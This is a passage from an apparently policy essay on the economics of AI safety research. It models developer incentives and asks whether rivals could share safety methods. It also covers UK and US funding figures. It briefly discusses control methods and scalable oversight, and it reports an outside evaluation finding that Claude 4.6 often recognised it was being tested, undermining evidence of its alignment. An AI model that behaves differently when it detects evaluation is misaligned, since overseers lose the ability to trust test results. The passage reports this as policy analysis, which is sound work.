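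When each system carries a 90 percent risk, a developer gains only 0.9 by being the first to apply the method, but 87 by being the last. With the same tax of 10, universal use and universal neglect are now both equilibria. Developers who trusted one another to apply the method would need little policing. This fits Hirshleifer's expectation that weakest-link goods suffer least from free riding, but it is little reassurance if one developer is reckless or does not believe in the danger.

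Companies face a commercial version of this problem. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless AI developer could devastate the industry, much as the accident at Three Mile Island hurt nuclear power. The developer's competitors would bear most of the losses, so each company has a strong incentive to take too little care. A rule requiring them all to be more careful might therefore raise their profits.

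De Neufville and Baum (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, classify these situations more broadly. They ask whether individual and group interests converge, as when companies choose a common technical platform, or diverge, as in a dangerous race. They also apply the two tests for a public good and ask whether the outcome depends on one actor or several. Finding a method can depend on one actor, while applying it depends on many. Whether the developers' interests diverge depends on the numbers. They diverge in the first example at a tax of 10, but mostly converge in the second, where the developers need assurance more than compulsion. According to the summary published by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where de Neufville and Baum worked, regulation, markets and self-organisation can each help, but none is likely to solve every problem of this kind.

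### One laboratory or several

One laboratory also may not be enough to find a method, because research often fails. If three independent programmes each have a 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7 percent. The second programme adds 21 percentage points and the third adds 14.7. A second attempt therefore adds 70 percent as much as the first, whereas it would be wasted in a pure best-shot good.

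This weakens the case for waiting. Suppose that success is worth 100 billion dollars to each of two states and that each research programme costs 18 billion. If A runs one programme, a second is still worth 21 billion to B on average, so B would fund it out of self-interest. Neither state would fund a third, which is worth only 14.7 billion to each, although the 29.4 billion it is worth to them together exceeds its cost. If a programme cost 25 billion, B would not fund the second, and each state would again have a reason to wait for the other to act.

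The 65.7 percent figure assumes that the programmes fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead there is a 50 percent chance that the problem is too hard for anyone to solve in time, and that otherwise each programme has an independent 60 percent chance of solving it. A single programme still succeeds 30 percent of the time, but the chance that at least one of three succeeds falls to 46.8 percent. Extra programmes are therefore most valuable when they try different ideas, and three teams that copy one another's plans may do little better than one.

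Researchers also build on work that others have finished. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from a model and a set of safety training data that another team had released, and neither project simply duplicated the other. The same is true of much of the work surveyed in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that the science of managing these risks "will also require collective effort". To the extent that research accumulates like this, it resembles an aggregate-effort good. A smaller country's contribution is useful even if a larger one spends more, but every country can still hope that others will do most of the work.

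### Making a method work on another system

A method that works on its inventor's system may not work on other developers' systems. Suppose all three developers in the first example apply it, but it has only a 50 percent chance of working on each system other than the inventor's. The average overall risk is then 11.6 percent instead of 3.0 percent, about the same as if one developer had refused to use it.

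Shang and colleagues studied one such problem. Developers usually make a language model safe after its main training, but this safety often weakens when someone trains the model further, even on harmless material. Safety built into the main training lasts better, but building it in is expensive, benefits only the model trained that way, and can make that model less useful.

They solved this by using a small model with built-in safety as a teacher. An ordinary model writes its own answers to safety-related prompts, and training moves its choice of each word or word fragment closer to the teacher's. They then trained the new model on school mathematics problems to see how much of its safety survived. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose by 5.0 percentage points, compared with 11.6 points for a model with ordinary safety training. The new model also averaged 48.2 percent on tests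 of knowledge, common sense and mathematics, compared with 27.4 percent for its teacher.

The method also improved two larger models from Meta's Llama family, which divide text into fragments differently from the teacher. So researchers can transfer safety improvements between developers' models, at least small ones, but doing so took a separate research project. Whoever funds a safety discovery may also have to fund adapting it to other developers' models.

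Other results are less encouraging. Several teams have reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology by filtering their training data, but Casper and colleagues report that one version of this approach did not work on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They suspect that success depends on how a team does the filtering, and developers often leave those details out of their reports.

Value loading and control probably differ in how widely one good result protects people. Value loading changes the model itself, so a method may depend heavily on how a particular developer trains its model. Once the method works, though, every copy of that model has the same values, at least until someone trains it further.

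Control methods may be easier to share than alignment methods. For example, the same software can hold suspicious payments for a person to check, whichever company's model proposed them. But someone has to keep that software running wherever the model is used. Casper and colleagues point out that safeguards outside an open-weight model don't protect against a user who runs it without them. For AI agents, Bengio and colleagues find that responsibility for managing risk is spread across developers, the businesses that deploy the agents, cloud providers and open-source projects. Control is therefore likely to have more weak links than alignment.

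### When one result would be enough

It is easy to imagine every developer adopting a safety technique that is simple to add and does little harm to a model's general abilities. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that these qualities make adoption more likely. Its own technique adds artificial text to the usual training data, needs no new algorithm, and appears to have only a marginal effect on general capabilities. If such a technique worked on every dangerous system, one laboratory's discovery could protect nearly everyone.

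A method's price can matter more than its effectiveness. In the example with three developers, if a method cuts a developer's risk to 1 percent but is so expensive that only one applies it, the overall risk is 19.8 percent. If a weaker method cuts each developer's risk only to 3 percent but all three apply it, the overall risk is 8.7 percent. A state that wants to protect itself might therefore do better to pay researchers to make an existing method cheaper than to look for a better one.

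But safety methods can have drawbacks that are hard to see. A filtering system described by Casper and colleagues used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also threw out many harmless documents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that training to improve one aspect of responsible AI, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse.

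A method may also spread because it makes a better product, such as a more reliable agent. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) lists liability and regulation alongside market forces as reasons why safety can be profitable. This supports the hopeful case only if what customers or courts reward also prevents a catastrophe. That is plausible for an agent that follows instructions reliably, but less so for protection against rare failures that no customer has seen, or against users who want the dangerous capability.

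The other hopeful possibility is that the first safe superintelligence could guard against the rest, so that one good result would protect everyone, as in asteroid defence. Wulfsohn's essay raises the idea that the first such system, or the people who control it, might have an unprecedented ability to shape the world. If a developer with a 1 percent risk built it first and could stop the other two from building anything dangerous, the overall risk would be 1 percent, lower than if all three had used the method and gone ahead.

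For this route to work, the safe developer has to arrive first, before another system does serious harm. Its lead must be large enough to stop every rival, and its owners must use that power to protect people who never chose them. Suppose that only the first system matters and that each of the three developers is equally likely to build it. If one of them uses the method, the risk is a third of 1 percent plus two thirds of 10 percent, or 7 percent. If the safety tax cuts that developer's chance of being first to one in five, the risk is 8.2 percent, not much below the 10 percent with no method. A state would gain most from this route if it already had the leading developer and could make it apply the method.

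Control research alone would not make this plan work. A system guarding against others would need considerable freedom to stop them, so one that people can contain but do not trust is a poor choice. The plan depends on solving value loading well enough to give a very powerful system that freedom.

### Whether developers use known methods

Safety practices spread, but unevenly. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of their most advanced models. The companies named in a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* include the large American developers, Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada, but no Chinese companies.

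The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine leading companies, reports the same gap. The five American companies had published frameworks, while the three Chinese companies and France's Mistral had not. No company scored above a C+, and one American company (xAI), one Chinese company (DeepSeek) and one European company (Mistral) failed. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, and the grades are subjective, but it is easy to check whether a company has published a framework.

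Nationality is only part of the explanation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that the amount of safety documentation for an open-weight model depends mostly on its developer and has almost no relation to its popularity. Wide use evidently does not push developers towards better documentation, but law sometimes does. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index credits Chinese rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents with giving Chinese companies a stronger baseline than Western ones on some measures.

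Casper and colleagues looked for specific safety methods in the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight models from 2025, each from a different organisation. All five models from American companies had documentation that mentioned selecting training data for safety, but only one of the five from Asia did. Only OpenAI reported testing how its model would behave after someone deliberately retrained it for harm, and no organisation reported training a model to resist such changes. Some developers may use methods they don't report. Others may be waiting for the methods to improve, since Casper and colleagues consider many of them immature.

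Government tests give more direct evidence. CAISI, the American government's centre for evaluating AI models, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. GLM-5.2 also seemed to resist some kinds of manipulation better than other Chinese open-weight models, so at least some protections are improving there. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), CAISI and its British counterpart tested another Chinese model, which its maker planned to release openly within days. The model was well behind the best American ones, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In one of ten attempts, it took over a small, weakly defended simulated network. The safeguards that American companies put on the public versions of their strongest models do not limit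 what people can do with this one.

Even companies that have adopted safety practices may not keep them. According to the 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their systems became too dangerous, and some now make their commitments conditional on what competitors do. A conditional promise is reasonable when one company's restraint achieves little alone, as in the example where each system carries a 90 percent risk. Such promises can support a high standard if every company expects the others to meet it, but they let one careless company lower the standard for all.

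Counting adopters may also overstate the protection. The November 2025 update cites an analysis by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development of 20 organisations that report on how they manage AI risks. Few of them systematically checked whether their documented controls worked in practice. In the first example, if three developers all announce that they have applied a method, but one has applied it so badly that it does nothing, the overall risk is 11.8 percent, four times what it would be if all three had applied it properly.

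## Can safety research be separated from capability and shared?

Developers can use a safety method only if they know about it, and whoever discovers one may keep it secret. A state or company has the most reason to do so when the method also makes AI more capable, because publishing it would help rivals catch up.

### One method, two effects

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make a language model both safer and more capable. People compare pairs of the model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which answers they will prefer. The developer then adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. This can teach the model to refuse to help with a crime, but it also teaches it to follow instructions and give more useful answers. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical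 Rivals Cooperate?*, cite RLHF as a safety technique that also improves performance. A country that shared a better version of RLHF with a rival to improve safety would probably also make the rival's models more capable.

Blomquist and colleagues call this problem the "safety-capability paradox". Their example is interpretability, which could help people supervise a model but could also enable more sophisticated and riskier applications.

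Some safety research also requires capable AI systems. Scalable oversight, for instance, is research on how to supervise AI on work that people can't fully check, often with help from other AI systems. According to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their companies. Testing how well this works requires access to similarly strong models and the computing power to run them. The best single effort may therefore have to come from a company that owns such a model, or from a government that can get access to one.

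Other safety work is easier to separate from capability. Blomquist and colleagues give the examples of tools that detect harmful content, incident response plans, shutdown mechanisms and access controls. They think technical alignment research, scalable oversight and reliability improvements are closely tied to capability. If they are right, rivals should find much of the work on control easier to share than the work on value loading.

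### Measuring the overlap

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure how strongly models' safety correlates with their capability. They scored 26 chat models' capability on 12 benchmarks, or standard tests, of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, then compared those scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100 percent would mean that the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to be less safe.

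| What the safety benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Not repeating back the answer a user wants | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

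Ren and colleagues found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they studied correlated closely with capability. They warn that this allows "safetywashing", in which companies or grant applicants present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

The study is only indirect evidence about sharing. It shows that more capable models score better on some safety tests, which doesn't prove that a method for raising those scores would make a model more capable. The results are more useful for deciding what to fund. If more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, companies will deliver that improvement anyway. Ren and colleagues therefore advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that will remain or get worse as models improve.

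Later evidence on the overlap is mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025) found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between a model's general ability and its tendency to behave safely. But in *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, more capable models generally behaved more safely.

The answer can even depend on how researchers score a single test. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Among 20 models, accuracy on all the records correlated at 0.71 with scores on a test of general knowledge, but accuracy on the safe records alone correlated at only 0.16. On the benchmark's official score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of 21 real models.

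*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same capability usually rank models in a similar order, while tests of the same safety property do not. This makes it hard to limit an agreement to safety research, because a funder can't easily check that the research it paid for improved safety, and a government can't easily tell how much capability it would give away by sharing a result.

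### Why a state may pay and keep the result

Suppose a research programme costs state A 40 billion dollars. It would make A's own systems safer and easier to control, which is worth 25 billion to A. If A published the results, B's systems would become safer too, which is worth another 10 billion to A. If the results also improve performance, they give A an advantage worth 30 billion if it keeps them secret, but only 5 billion if B has them as well. A's net gains, in billions, are:

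| | Results improve safety only | Results also improve performance |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps them secret | −15 | 15 |
| A publishes them | −5 | 0 |

A won't pay for research that improves only safety, though it would gladly publish the results. It will pay for research that also improves performance, but it then keeps the results secret, so B's systems remain as dangerous as before. A link to capability can therefore get safety research funded that otherwise wouldn't be, but it also gives the funder a reason to stop the results from becoming a public good.

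A company faces a similar choice, but over profits rather than national advantage. Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling safety research a global public good could discourage companies from investing in it, if people expect them to pay for it and give away the results. In the example, a rule that forced A to publish would reduce its gain from 15 billion to zero, so A would have no reason to start.

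It may be possible to publish only part of the results. If A can release a version that gives B most of the safety but little of the performance, A gains 8 billion from B's greater safety, keeps 27 billion of its own advantage, and nets 20 billion, which is better than complete secrecy. Blomquist and colleagues suggest this kind of sharing, through selective disclosure or intermediaries that both sides trust. The benefit depends on separating the safety from the performance, so research on how to do that could be worth funding in its own right.

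### What rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues consider four ways in which working with a rival on safety could go wrong. The work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than its partner, expose other national secrets, or give someone an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. They apply these concerns to four areas of research:

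| Area | Example | A main concern | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security | Easier |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | States may push for standards that favour them | Easier |
| Infrastructure | Running a shared computing cluster | A partner may misuse it or tamper with it | Harder |
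| Evaluations | Testing a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks | Tests may reveal secrets or ways to improve a model | Harder |

Evaluations are hard to share partly because testers try to draw out a model's best performance to see how dangerous it could be. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers now build this instruction into their reasoning models. A tester who shared a new technique like this with a rival would also make the rival's models more capable. Tests for false or biased content carry less of this risk, so rivals could cooperate on some evaluations.

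Verification can reveal less, because an inspector may only need to confirm what the other side has already declared. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries may fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. They also suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people to find flaws, so that neither side can easily hide a back door.

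These ratings come from researchers at Western institutions, and a Chinese team might be more worried about American inspectors in Chinese data centres. The two easier areas could help with applying a safety method or slowing down, but they do little to produce new methods. Protocols mostly record what researchers already know, and verification helps check whether developers are keeping their promises. Research on how well monitoring and control systems work is more promising, since Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could cooperate on it with less risk than on testing the models themselves.

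RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious, suggesting that the United States might do better to avoid technical matters altogether and instead discuss how to manage risks and report incidents. That would rule out much of the verification work that Bucknall and colleagues favour. By contrast, the Chinese and Western scientists whose statement appeared in Noema in 2024 wanted international teams to develop verification methods and try to break them, so that all sides would trust the results.

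The Singapore Consensus is the most optimistic of these documents. It uses the term "area of mutual interest" for research that competitors can share with little risk to themselves, and compares it to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. Its examples include standards for managing risk, thresholds for deciding when a risk is too high, and some verification methods and risk evaluations. Sensitive intellectual property may be an exception. The Consensus does not independently support Bucknall and colleagues, because it cites their paper on this point and Sören Mindermann, one of its lead writers, also co-wrote that paper.

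The list of participants is more impressive. The meeting in May 2026 drew contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. Officials came from the British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes and the European Union's AI Office, and researchers came from a think tank under China's industry ministry. However, the list includes nobody working for the American government, and agreeing that a topic is safe to share doesn't oblige anyone to share it.

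### The locks on nuclear weapons

Rivals shared safety technology even during the Cold War. Permissive action links (PALs) are devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. On 6 June 1962, President Kennedy decided to buy them for all American nuclear weapons placed with NATO commands, including those with allied forces. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), which records the decision, notes that the Atomic Energy Commission would need extra money to carry it out.

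The United States shared much less with the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s, it gave the Soviets basic designs for the devices but withheld sensitive information about its weapons. Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), say this was possible because both countries could see the benefit of preventing an accidental escalation, and because early PALs were simple enough for the Americans to explain without giving away weapons secrets. RAND also concludes from the case that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation.

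A PAL is an ideal technology to share because it makes a bomb harder to misuse without making it more powerful. The closest equivalents in AI are probably the shutdown mechanisms and access controls that Blomquist and colleagues consider separable from capability. RLHF is a poor match because it changes how well the whole model works.

Ding's point about simplicity is also a warning, because some AI safety methods need a lot of adaptation before they work on another developer's model. Shang and colleagues found this when they moved safety training between small models. If American engineers had to help adapt a method to a Chinese company's best system, they would learn a good deal about that system, and the Chinese engineers would learn about American methods. Neither government is likely to welcome this. A method that a rival can apply from a written description would be much easier to share.

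The United States had developed PALs to protect its own weapons, so it gave up very little by explaining them to the Soviet Union. This is good evidence that a state will sometimes give a safety method to its rival, but weak evidence that it would pay for new research for the rival's benefit.

Even cooperation that benefits both sides can break down. China and the United States jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security (NTI, 2026). Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026, which maintains some personal contacts.

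### What companies and scientists publish

It is hard to know how much safety research companies keep secret, because counts of published papers leave out unpublished work. Omissions from the published work give some idea. For example, Casper and colleagues describe incomplete reports on data filtering, from which a rival can learn that filtering is possible but not how to do it well.

Companies publish some findings that reflect badly on their own products. The Singapore Consensus cites a detailed report by Anthropic on how attackers used its model in largely automated cyberattacks in 2025. In 2026, Anthropic also published an evaluation by an outside group, Apollo Research, which concluded that its tests couldn't provide reliable evidence of Claude 4.6's alignment because the model so often recognised that it was being tested. Other developers can learn what to look for from such reports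 without learning how to build a more capable model.

Government institutes share test results and testing software. Britain's institute created a testing platform, Inspect, and a Singaporean foundation created another, Moonshot. The international network of AI safety institutes used both in a joint trial. The British and American institutes published a joint assessment of OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024. But a test of whether a model can help someone attack a power grid may contain information that a government would share only with close allies.

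According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese scientists collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries do. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-authors. The complete figures end in 2022, before much of the recent growth in AI and in the rivalry over it, so the Singapore meeting is better evidence that researchers from both countries are still willing to work together.

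This openness has also helped to spread capability. In 2015, a team at Microsoft Research Asia, which the company had set up partly to draw on Chinese talent, introduced a neural network design that greatly advanced AI research worldwide. Such cases may make governments hesitate to encourage joint work, even on safety.

Contact between the two governments has been much more limited. They held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, their leaders agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues add that American export controls on advanced chips have made cooperation on AI harder.

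### Which results are public goods in practice

The clearest public goods in AI safety are published incident reports, open testing software, agreed definitions, and academic papers whose methods don't make models more capable. Anyone can use them, and a country gives up little when its rivals do. Companies have less reason to pay for this work than for research that improves their products, so public money is likely to make the most difference here.

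Tests for dangerous cyber or biological skills are closer to a club good than a public good. Britain and the United States can both use the same test without making it less useful to each other, but they can keep others from seeing it. Withholding a test protects sensitive information, but a developer in a rival country may then have to discover the same danger for itself.

Safety methods that also improve performance are public goods only after they become known. Even if companies keep them secret only temporarily, as Blomquist and colleagues expect, the delay could matter a great deal. If one of the three companies in Gan's 18-month race found a safety method at the start and kept it secret for a year, the other two would have only six months to adapt it and start using it. A government that pays for such research can require the results to be released sooner, but it has much less say over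 what a company discovers with its own money.

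## What governments, companies and donors have paid

The four views imply different budgets. If the hopeful view is right, some state that isn't racing should be making a substantial attempt at the research. If states are waiting for one another, most should pay little, and those that do pay should cut back when others start paying. If states are racing, money and people should move towards making AI more capable. If rivals take the shared danger seriously, even the leading countries should give something up to be careful.

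These expectations are hard to check because governments use "AI safety" and "AI security" for several kinds of spending. A grant to a university team looking for a way to detect hidden goals in a model pays for technical safety research. A laboratory that measures how well a new model can break into a network is doing evaluation, which finds problems but doesn't usually fix them. A programme that uses AI to find holes in a hospital's software is cyber defence. It protects the hospital but doesn't make AI systems do what their makers intend. Wulfsohn's argument is about technical safety research, so spending on evaluation and cyber defence is weaker evidence for or against it.

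### Britain's institute and its research grants

Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most advanced models and does research. The science ministry allotted it £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million a year for the four years to 2029–30 (DSIT, 2025). The ministry intended the money to maintain the institute's existing work, not to expand it.

£240 million is a lot for this field but only about 0.4 percent of the £58.5 billion that DSIT plans to spend on research and development in the same period. The national weather service gets about six times the £240 million, and the space agency nearly 12 times.

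The budget has a single line for the institute, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money goes to research and how much to testing. The Alignment Project, which the institute leads, is easier to classify because it exists to fund alignment research. It started as a £15 million fund, according to the UK government's call for applications, *The Alignment Project*. The government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that by February 2026 the fund had over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries.

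The UK AI Security Institute lists 16 funders on the Alignment Project's website. They include the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several private donors. The £27 million is therefore partly private money, though nobody has published each funder's share.

Researchers can't count on the project for a steady income. In February the UK government expected a second round to open in the summer. By August the UK AI Security Institute was telling applicants it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it still expected to offer other academic grants. The institute's earlier Challenge Fund was smaller, at £5 million with up to £200,000 for each project, according to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*.

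A second British body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), funds high-risk research. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme that originally aimed to build AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. The agency planned to give one non-profit £18 million for the machine-learning part and paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals.

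ARIA cancelled that award in November 2025. David Dalrymple, who directed the programme, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models were improving faster than he had expected, and that he now thought many of the capabilities he had planned to fund would arrive "soon by default". He decided to concentrate on mathematical tools that ARIA would release openly and that he hoped would also help people oversee AI systems that do research. ARIA is now inviting teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs that it works as specified, so much of the programme has moved from safety research to cyber defence.

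### What Britain added in October 2026

On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury announced another £120 million for the AI Security Institute (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), but did not say how many years the money would cover. Spread evenly over the three financial years to March 2030, it would raise the institute's yearly budget from £60 million to £100 million.

The announcement also included £165 million for defence against biological threats and £130 million for cyber defence. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) adds up the listed items and counts £415 million of the £621 million as security spending, though neither sum is an official government total. The institute's £120 million is 29 percent of the security money. None of the security items is reserved for alignment research, but the institute can presumably spend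 part of its share on it.

Public goods theory predicts roughly this division. When British engineers repair a power station's software, Britain gets most of the benefit, whereas a published alignment method would help Japan as much as Britain. A government that thinks mainly of its own citizens therefore has more reason to pay for the repair. Disease surveillance falls between the two, because early warning of an outbreak is also useful abroad.

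The timing suggests that visible failures helped to secure the funding. A year earlier, DSIT had planned a flat budget for the institute. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had since been involved in security incidents during testing, which put pressure on governments to act. That is a plausible cause, but timing can mislead. The Chelyabinsk meteor also seemed to explain a rise in asteroid funding, which the White House had planned before the meteor struck.

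### What the United States pays for

The American counterpart is CAISI, part of the government's standards agency, NIST. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to the wording quoted by Federal Budget IQ.

The administration has asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027, while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes overall from $843.9 million to $729.2 million (NIST, 2026). Congress is likely to change the budget substantially, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026). The same budget would cut about $707 million from the main civilian cyber defence agency, so not every government shares Britain's preference for cyber defence.

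CAISI mostly does evaluation. In May 2026 it agreed with AI companies to test models before release and to do "targeted research" on their capabilities and security, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Little of its money is likely to go to outside researchers looking for new alignment methods.

Officials mostly defend this spending as a way for the United States to stay ahead. NIST says the increase is needed to speed up innovation and secure American dominance over foreign competitors. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of the U.S. House asked for full funding of NIST's work on interpretability, testing and security, saying it would help the country keep its lead. This private return attracts funding, but it favours work that helps American products over work that protects everyone.

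CAISI is only part of the American effort. DARPA's AI Forge programme covers control and interpretability, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for much of the country's university research. The British institute's £60 million a year is about $80 million at the exchange rate Hürriyet Daily News uses. That is about eight times CAISI's 2026 allocation, though Britain's economy is roughly an eighth the size of America's.

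Several other governments pay for some safety work. Canada and Australia contribute to the Alignment Project, while Japan, South Korea and the European Union employ officials who work on AI safety. British and American budgets don't show how much these governments spend. China's figures are harder to compare, but that isn't evidence that it spends little.

### Spending on other kinds of AI work

Both countries spend far more on developing and using AI. Britain's 2025 Spending Review set aside £2 billion for a plan to expand computing power and AI businesses, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That sum includes £240 million for the AI Security Institute, about 12 percent of the total, and up to £500 million for a unit that supports British AI companies.

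In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, a programme to promote AI in scientific research. That is 500 times CAISI's 2026 allocation. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the money will come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies, while total federal research funding is set to fall in 2027. Members of Congress also asked about nearly $1 billion in grants that the NSF had held up. University safety researchers who depend on the NSF may have to compete for a shrinking budget, and could improve their chances by describing their work as AI for science.

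Not all of the $5 billion is spending on the race to superintelligence. The Genesis Mission will pay for datasets, laboratories and research awards, and research such as using AI to find a better battery material does not bring superintelligence much closer. The comparison is better evidence of the government's priorities than of how much it spends on AI capability.

The table separates the main public programmes by use. Adding its rows would count some money twice. For instance, the institute's core budget is part of the £2 billion plan.

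| Programme | Amount | Date | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (UK-led) | Over £27 million, partly private | First grants February 2026 | Research grants |
| Challenge Fund (UK) | £5 million | Before the Alignment Project | Research grants |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | £66 million, then £60 million a year | 2025–26, then to 2029–30 | Evaluation and research |
| Addition to the institute (UK) | £120 million | Announced October 2026 | Evaluation, research and standards |
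| CAISI (US) | Up to $10 million | Fiscal year 2026 | Evaluation |
| CAISI (US), requested | $28 million | Fiscal year 2027 | Evaluation |
| All NIST work on AI (US) | At least $55 million | Fiscal year 2026 | Research and measurement |
| Safeguarded AI (UK) | £59 million | Redirected November 2025 | Mathematical tools, now largely for cyber defence |
| Two new cyber programmes (UK) | £130 million | Announced October 2026 | Cyber defence |
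| AI Opportunities Action Plan (UK) | £2 billion | 2025 Spending Review | General AI |
| Genesis Mission (US) | $5 billion | Pledged July 2026 | AI for science |

Private investment is larger still. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI was seeking to raise at least $30 billion in September. That round would fund Britain's institute, at £60 million a year, for more than 350 years.

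### What officials say about speed and safety

Some American officials have said they would accept more danger to move faster. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth called military AI a race when he ordered the armed forces to put AI into a range of systems. He said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Arbel and Tokson 2026, *The AI Race Isn’t Real*). Vice President Vance has worried that if the United States paused for safety, Americans could end up "enslaved" to AI controlled by China.

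Hegseth was talking about how soon to use AI. His statement resembles the trade-off in *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams give up safety to gain speed, but a government can deploy systems quickly and still pay researchers to make the next ones safer. Linking his statement to research funding would require evidence that officials who are impatient with delay also refuse to fund research.

The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan is evidence that a government can treat AI as a race and still support safety research. The plan opens by describing a race for global dominance, and Arbel and Tokson treat it as part of a turn against regulation. But it also recommends federal investment in interpretability, control and robustness (how well a system keeps working in unusual or hostile conditions). DARPA's AI Forge covers much the same subjects. The White House can't appropriate money through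 such a plan, so the recommendation is a statement of intent, and budgets are better evidence of whether the government will pay for this research.

The US government has also slowed down one of the country's leading AI companies, which suggests that it cares about more than speed. In June 2026 it effectively took two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by placing export controls on them, according to Fortune (2026). It then worked with Anthropic to improve the models' security before letting them return.

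In August the White House, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others reviewed a framework for evaluating models, but the White House refused to publish it. Fortune reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling". Secrecy makes the framework a club good at best, because foreign developers can't apply it and outside researchers can't find its mistakes.

British ministers put more emphasis on restraint. In October 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", as quoted in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government also promised to support AI verification but left the details for later. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification one of the easier areas for rivals to share.

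In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said that no country could meet these challenges alone, because developers distribute increasingly capable models openly. This fairly describes applying safety methods, and it is compatible with one country paying to find them. Britain can also ask for restraint more easily than the United States could, since most of the companies that restraint would slow down are American.

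### The White House Accord

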